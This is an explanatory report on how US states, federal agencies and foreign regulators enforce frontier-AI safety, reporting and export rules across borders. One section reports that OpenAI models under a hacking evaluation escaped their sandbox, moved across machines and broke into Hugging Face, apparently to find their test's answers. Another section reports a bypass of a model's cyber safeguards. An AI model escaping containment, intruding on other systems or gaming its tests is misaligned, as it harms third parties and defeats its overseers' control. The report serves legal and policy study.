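# How far AI developers that operate across borders depend on states to enforce safety and computing-power rules

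## What does it mean for an AI developer to depend on a state for enforcement?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Nearly all of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, are based in the United States or China, but their data centres are in many countries and their customers are almost everywhere. Governments worry that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape their operators' control. Some governments have therefore passed laws that require developers to test their models and report on them, and some restrict who may obtain the chips on which the models run. Inspectors, courts and licensing offices enforce these rules, but their powers mostly end at their own country's border.

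Developers also do a good deal that no law requires. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set levels of danger. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. So a company that tests a model before release may be obeying a state or following its own policy, and the two look alike from outside. The company depends on the state for enforcement to the extent that it would stop such practices if the state could no longer act.

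### Three powers, and the one that stops at the border

Lawyers call a state's authority over people and companies its jurisdiction, and divide it into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes their definitions from the Restatement (Fourth), the American Law Institute's summary of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is a state's authority to "exercise its power to compel compliance with law", for example by arresting someone, seizing documents or inspecting a building.

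The classic statement of the limits on these powers is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 judgment in the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus cut a Turkish collier in two on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France objected that Turkey had no right to try him. The Court ruled that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a custom or a treaty allows it. It found no such ban on applying a state's laws, or the jurisdiction of its courts, to acts abroad, and no rule that barred Turkey from prosecuting. Turkey was able to punish the officer because the ship had put into a Turkish port. If the Lotus had sailed to Marseille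 instead, Turkey would still have had the law and the court to try him, but he would have been out of its reach.

The limits on making law for foreigners remain loose. A state needs a genuine connection with what it regulates, but under the Restatement, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, conduct abroad qualifies if it has a substantial effect inside the state's territory. *Jurisdiction Unbound*, a working paper by the international lawyer Nico Krisch, concludes that practice has stretched the idea of territory so far that major economies face few constraints when they regulate business abroad. For example, California's AI laws cover any company that makes an AI system accessible to California residents, wherever the company is registered or has its offices, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). A country with no AI industry could adopt the same provision.

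Lawyers disagree more about which cases courts may hear. The Restatement says that, apart from immunities, customary international law puts almost no limit on courts hearing civil cases, while Ryngaert thinks it potentially does limit them. Many countries' own laws add further limits. A court that hears a case can give judgment against a company with no property in the country, but the winning side may be unable to collect.

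Even the ban on enforcement abroad has become less clear online. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, describes the ban as absolute in principle but considers the law unsettled on orders that tell an internet company to hand over data it stores in another country. States issue such orders anyway. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, cites Belgian courts that required a US-based service provider to turn over data or pay penalties. She counts these orders as exercises of enforcement power and argues that international law should tolerate them within limits. The same reasoning applies to AI developers' test results and incident logs, which are also digital records. But the penalties behind such orders put pressure on a company only if it has an office, a bank account or customers within the state's reach.

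### One model in three countries

Suppose a company with its headquarters in the United States trains a model called Heron there, runs it on servers in Norway and sells it to banks and hospitals in Brazil. The United States is the home state, where the developer has its headquarters, senior staff and most of its assets. Norway is a host state because it has data centres that run the model. The United States is also a host state because the training took place there. Brazil is a market state because people use Heron there but the developer is based elsewhere.

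All three states can write laws about Heron, but they differ in what they can do to a company that ignores those laws. With a suitable statute, American officials can question the engineers, search the offices and seize the model itself. Norwegian officials can inspect the data centre and shut it down, though the company may already have a copy of Heron on servers elsewhere. Brazil can forbid its own banks and hospitals to use the model and can fine the developer, but the fine may go unpaid if the developer keeps no money there. The United States, as the home state, also has a legal advantage. A state's right to regulate its own nationals abroad is largely uncontested, as Ryngaert notes, and states use it on companies incorporated at home. The United States could therefore make rules for what the company does in Brazil and enforce them in California, whereas Brazil would need American consent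 to send an inspector to California.

How much this matters depends on the duty. Safety testing covers experiments that show, for instance, whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The evidence is on the developer's own machines, usually in the home state. Reporting covers what the developer must tell the authorities or the public, such as its safety framework or a serious incident. People in a market state may well notice an incident first, but the logs needed to explain it are stored elsewhere. Rules on access to computing power decide who may buy or rent advanced chips. The best-known are export controls, which require a government licence before a listed item goes to certain countries or persons. Because chips are physical goods, customs officers can hold shipments of them.

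### Which models the rules cover

Legislators do not want to burden every small firm with these duties, so several laws apply them only above a training-compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra obligations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. If 10,000 chips each completed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would pass the EU threshold after about 29 days and the Californian one after about 290, so a model that finished training on day 100 would fall under the EU rule only.

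A threshold is attractive because a developer can work out in advance, from its own training plan, whether the law will cover it. But Ansari points out that the European threshold and the 10^26 reporting threshold in a since-revoked US executive order both leave out inference, the computation a finished model performs when it answers a request. A developer that lets a model reason for longer, or samples many answers, might get a capability from 10^24 training operations that would otherwise take 10^26. It can also fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components or expand a model it already has. Enforcement is also difficult because a finished model doesn't show how many operations went into it. A foreign regulator has to rely on the developer's records or a cloud provider's, or make an estimate that the developer can dispute.

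### Four steps of enforcement

In the everyday sense, enforcement has four steps: a state writes a rule, detects a possible breach, decides whether it occurred, and imposes a consequence. The first step uses the power to prescribe, and the third uses the power to adjudicate. Detecting breaches and imposing consequences both tend to require compulsion, so a border hinders both. An inspector who enters a building without consent is using state power, just as a bailiff is.

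Clearview AI, a US company with a database of billions of face photographs, shows how a case can pass the first three steps and fail at the last. European regulators concluded that the company had broken the EU's data protection law, which covers firms that process EU residents' data from abroad. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and banned the use of its service in the Netherlands, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that Clearview's chief legal officer called the decision "unenforceable" and said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU. France had fined the company €20 million in 2022 and threatened a further €100,000 for each day of delay. The French regulator added €5.2 million after it received no proof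 of compliance, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*.

Italy's €20 million fine of 2022 was also still unpaid three years later, and Italian data was still on Clearview's servers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). The regulator was working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to serve the company official notice. Solomon (2025), an investigative outlet, attributes the failure to collect to Clearview apparently having no offices, assets or representatives in the EU, and to the lack of a treaty that lets EU countries collect such fines in the United States.

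Imposing a consequence can also create a new need for detection. Suppose a court orders a developer to destroy a dangerous model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot easily confirm the deletion, because people can quickly copy a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and further training can disguise a derivative. In practice the court relies on the firm's own sworn statement. An agency with continuing supervision may be able to check compliance, but a court issuing a single order often cannot. This is partly why it makes sense to assess a state's ability to enforce its rules separately from the rules themselves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national governance, does this by listing joint investigations and enforcement against foreign AI providers under a different heading from a country's rules on AI agents.

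A developer's dependence on a state at any of the four steps can be defined as the share of its compliance that would vanish if the state dropped out of that step. Suppose a law contains ten duties and a developer meets eight. If the regulator could no longer impose consequences and the developer still met six, it would have dropped two of the eight, so its dependence at the fourth step would be 25%. If the regulator kept its fines but lost its inspectors, the figure might be quite different.

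Nobody can observe this share directly, because it compares the world with one in which the state did not act. Indirect evidence comes from what developers did before a law took effect, what they did after a government repealed one, and how the same developer behaves in countries with and without a regulator. A low figure can describe a developer that would behave well anyway. If a developer ignores a law completely, as Clearview appears to have done with these orders, there is no compliance to lose, so the measure does not apply.

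### Comply, evade or leave

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, says a company facing a costly new rule can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first one. Google evaded European rules with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, while European readers could still use the service. Evasion is expensive for a business with large physical assets in the regulating country, since the state can seize them, and much cheaper for a digital service. Google and Meta withdrew from China because they did not want to meet some of its requirements.

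Whether a company complies, leaves the market or evades the rule depends on how much profit it can expect to keep. Let M be its profit in the market, C the cost of complying, F the fine, p the chance that it ends up paying the fine, and q the chance that it loses the market. A company that complies keeps M − C, one that leaves keeps nothing, and one that evades can expect to keep M − pF − qM. The company therefore does best by complying if C is less than both M and pF + qM. Otherwise, it evades if pF + qM is less than M, and leaves if not. The same calculation applies to a company that moves nothing and keeps selling in breach of the rule.

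With invented figures, let M be $2 billion, C $50 million and F $1 billion. The table varies the two probabilities.

| Chance of paying the fine (p) | Chance of losing the market (q) | Expected loss from evading (pF + qM) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $70m | Complying |
| 3% | 1% | $50m | Neither has an edge |
| 2.5% | 1% | $45m | Evading |
| 2.5% | 2% | $65m | Complying |

The company leaves only in a harsher case, say if complying cost $2.5 billion and the state could certainly shut it out.

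The probability p combines most of the four steps. If a regulator has a 50% chance of detecting the breach, a 40% chance of then winning its case and a 25% chance of collecting the money, p is 5%. Halving any one of these chances lowers p to 2.5%, which in this example is enough to make a company stop obeying. A huge fine does little if nobody can collect it, even in the EU, which ties its maximum fine for general-purpose models to worldwide turnover.

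Losing the market is a different kind of threat, because a state can often carry it out at home. Brazil can forbid Brazilian banks to use Heron without American help. In the figures above, one more percentage point on q adds $20 million to the expected loss, while one more on p adds $10 million. Clearview is probably a poor guide to how a frontier developer would behave, because by its own account it had no customers in the EU, so M was close to zero and a ban cost it almost nothing. A developer with billions at stake in a market has much more reason to comply, even if it keeps no assets there.

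The model leaves out several things that matter, including reputation. A public finding that a company hid a dangerous test result could drive away customers and staff even in countries where it broke no law, which makes evasion less attractive. The home state can have the opposite effect. It may threaten tariffs against a country that fines its companies, and so lower both p and q, or its own law may prevent them from complying. Shurson gives an example from email, where US law generally prevents American providers from disclosing the contents of messages without an order from a US court, even if a foreign police force demands them. The model also covers only a single round, so it leaves out how governments respond to evasion. Lancieri and colleagues think that evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies know that a state can widen its law. The US Congress did so in 2018, after a court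 had ruled that Microsoft need not give the FBI emails stored in Europe.

The example's largest omission may be the company's own interest in safety. A developer that would run most of the required tests anyway, to avoid a disaster or satisfy its customers, bears only the cost of the law's additional requirements. If it would have spent $40 million of the $50 million regardless, C is $10 million, and the 1% chance of losing the market, an expected loss of $20 million, is enough to make it comply even if no regulator collects a fine.

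## Which safety duties can US authorities enforce against developers based there?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, so American officials have a home government's full powers over them. But Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models, and the safety duties that bind developers come from a handful of states, mainly California.

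### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

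A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

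SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with its own framework, which turns the company's promises into legal duties, but it doesn't name any test the developer must run or any result a model must achieve. The company can also rewrite a promise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows a company to do this openly, but not to keep the promise on its website and ignore it.

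New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern but has a shorter reporting deadline, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a law firm summary on the legal news site Mondaq, gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

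| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500m a year | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they publish | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model | Safety framework |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
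| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since approved SB 315, which shares this basic design but requires third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally included such a requirement, but it was removed after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one in July 2025 and took it out before the final vote. The difference matters for enforcement because, without mandatory outside evaluation, authorities in California and New York mostly learn what developers choose to find out about their own models.

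The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the category starts at $500 million. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up that trained a model above the threshold would have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under the clause if it didn't. On the calculation of costs and fines described earlier, such a law might still work because compliance costs little. The legislators noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of the reporting was consistent or sufficient.

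### How far a Californian law travels

A developer usually trains a model once and sells the same weights everywhere. If the company behind Heron, the imaginary model used by Brazilian hospitals, had its headquarters in San Francisco, its SB 53 framework would cover the model itself, not just its Californian users. A Brazilian official could read the risk summary on the company's website. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk isn't limited to harm inside California, so an incident that killed 60 people in São Paulo could count as catastrophic.

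The company would report that incident to California, however, and Brazil might never see the report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Under SB 53, officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but foreign regulators aren't on the list. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or US national security. People abroad therefore benefit from any extra care developers take because of the law, but can't call on California to enforce it for them.

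SB 53 might also cover a developer in Hangzhou that passes the threshold, but California would have the same trouble collecting a fine from it that European regulators had with Clearview. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it.

California has a financial stake in the companies it supervises. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August 2026 report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a multi-billion-dollar budget deficit into a surplus. A company that can threaten to move its headquarters therefore has some leverage over the state, although California still sued OpenAI.

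### The first year of enforcement

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had become public. The first known accusation came in February, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and possibly the new law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, so the group couldn't take the matter to court itself.

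A much more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software libraries. According to KQED, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They had apparently reasoned that it might store the answers to their test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation.

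On KQED's reading, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. The exclusion arguably does not apply here, contrary to KQED's suggestion, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A prosecutor making that argument would still have to prove that the models used deceptive techniques and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is odd for a safety law to leave a developer with a good argument for not reporting that it lost control of a model that attacked another company.

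OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, presents this as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. The request may also serve OpenAI's interests, because a company that has already had to disclose an embarrassing incident loses little if its rivals must disclose theirs.

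California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but the case rests on two older and broader laws. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a whole community.

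Under those laws, Bonta is seeking remedies that SB 53's penalty clause does not offer. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each occasion as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to about $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. An injunction on how it tests models would matter far more. Because it would apply before release, it would affect every country where OpenAI sells them.

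No court has yet ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair point about the industry, but it is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, because a polluting factory is still liable when its neighbours pollute too.

The dispute over evidence shows that even the home state relies on the company to investigate itself. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Although the company, its engineers and a friendly court are all in the same city, he still didn't have a full list of incidents four months after the attack. Some of the delay may be technical. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of training and evaluation data for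 similar episodes, using some 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). No attorney general's office could do a search on that scale alone. By the end of September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

States where OpenAI is not based are also investigating or suing it. Alabama's attorney general issued his own subpoena in August, after a coalition of states wrote to the company demanding answers (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Alabama is in a much stronger position to enforce a judgment than a foreign country where OpenAI sells its services,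 because the US Constitution generally requires American states to honour each other's court judgments.

### What the federal government can use

Federal officials have shown more interest in testing frontier models since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considered compulsory review before release, but CSIS explains that the June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements with the companies. The accord on internal controls and audits that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September is also voluntary. The government did compel Anthropic in June, using export controls to block foreigners'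 access to two of its models, but those controls govern who may use a model, not how its developer tests it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a more general power to police unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it monitors its models constantly and doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deception, much as Bonta does under Californian law. It can't use this power to punish a developer simply for having no safety framework, because no federal statute requires one. An FTC official has confirmed an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, Infobae reports, citing Reuters. The investigation had produced no public case by early December.

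The Trump administration has spent more effort on stopping states from regulating AI. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme's funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law. The second argument is difficult to make because there is no federal statute on frontier models.

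Political pressure can work faster, at least before a bill passes. Utah's HB 286, written by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have applied above the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, along with child-protection plans for popular chatbots, and to report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, though it doesn't prove that the bill would otherwise have passed. Voters don't seem to have minded the bill, since Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican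 primary that June with 69.5% of the vote.

### The contest over pre-emption

Only Congress can settle the matter through pre-emption, by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. It has been reluctant to do so thus far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The main pre-emption bill since then has been the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026.

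The bill would require developers above 10^26 operations to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No state law described above grants such a power. In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover. State rules that protect minors would remain in force. It appears that lawsuits like Bonta's might also remain possible, since consumer and nuisance law long predate AI and apply to every business.

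On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version in which Section 9(b) sets a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. States could keep any law that protects the public more than the federal one does. If Congress set a ten-day deadline for incident reports, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be overridden. Trahan has not released the full text. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Politico has reported that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

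Senators had been drafting a bill with different terms. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters, as cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and had published no text by mid-September. They hadn't agreed how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

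The industry's best argument is that a frontier model is a single product. If Illinois requires an outside evaluation and New York requires a report within three days, a developer will probably do both for the whole country, and people in Ohio will live under rules that their own representatives never voted on. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, adds that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate is much less convincing. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group's economist, using his own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. His analysis also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, which cover far more than frontier safety, so repealing SB 53 and its two counterparts would do little about the rest.

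State officials reply that a ceiling would leave enforcement to one federal administration, which might not want to enforce anything. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a separate House proposal for a three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Events in 2026 support their argument, as California investigated and sued a developer over a loss of control while the federal government mostly relied on voluntary agreements. State officials want federal regulation as well as their own. In September a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

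A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would meet most of the states' objection, and it would let Congress add an emergency power that the states lack. But it would leave the industry with much of the patchwork of state laws it wants to abolish, which is presumably why Obernolte has hesitated.

The November elections strengthened supporters of a federal floor but didn't give them enough votes to act alone. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, Lau and colleagues report. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress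 ends in January will have to start again. As of 4 December, lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones at all, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). New York's law will take effect a few days before the new Congress begins.

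## Can the US government stop a model from being used abroad?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from customers in every country, including the United States. It used export controls, which it had until then applied to AI mainly by restricting chip sales. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models.

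### From voluntary review to worldwide shutdown

Trump signed that executive order on 2 June, amid concern that new models could find and exploit software flaws faster than anyone could repair them. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary review for models above a certain threshold. A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because he feared it would slow innovation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other pre-release work, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage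 for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

Developers could also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, but the order set no criteria for choosing them, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A foreign bank or hospital that wanted early access therefore couldn't tell whether it might qualify.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to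 suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the letter. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks, giving the government's account, said that a partner both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon work and accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety. In his account, the government imposed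 the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow, saying it had revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that hardly any new model could be released if the government treated every such finding as grounds for a recall.

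Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests that support the company's version. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from China. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. But *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) notes that it remains unclear whether any third party checked the original claim.

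Some observers suspected that Commerce sent the June letter in retaliation. In February and March, after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record justifying those measures as "slim". The judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Her ruling didn't cover the June letter and doesn't establish why Commerce sent it, but it makes the suspicion harder to dismiss, particularly as the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with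 similar abilities.

On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 from 1 July.

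### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what needs a licence and for which destinations. BIS usually has to publish a rule to change them, but it can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, with immediate effect. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chips for China. They normally concern specific customers and often precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), and a letter covering every foreign person in the world was unprecedented.

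The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, gave two legal grounds. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd because it applies only to particular countries. The letter's licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer.

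It is also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. An ordinary export means sending or taking a controlled item out of the country. The regulations also recognise a deemed export, which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model sold in Brazil, gave a copy of its weights to a Brazilian engineer in San Francisco, the law could treat this as an export to Brazil even though the file never left the country.

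Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The effect on a Brazilian bank that uses Heron over the internet would be very different for each.

| What the control covers | Who needs a licence | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | None, since it never receives the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who would receive such answers | It can still use Heron for ordinary work |
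| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | It loses access |

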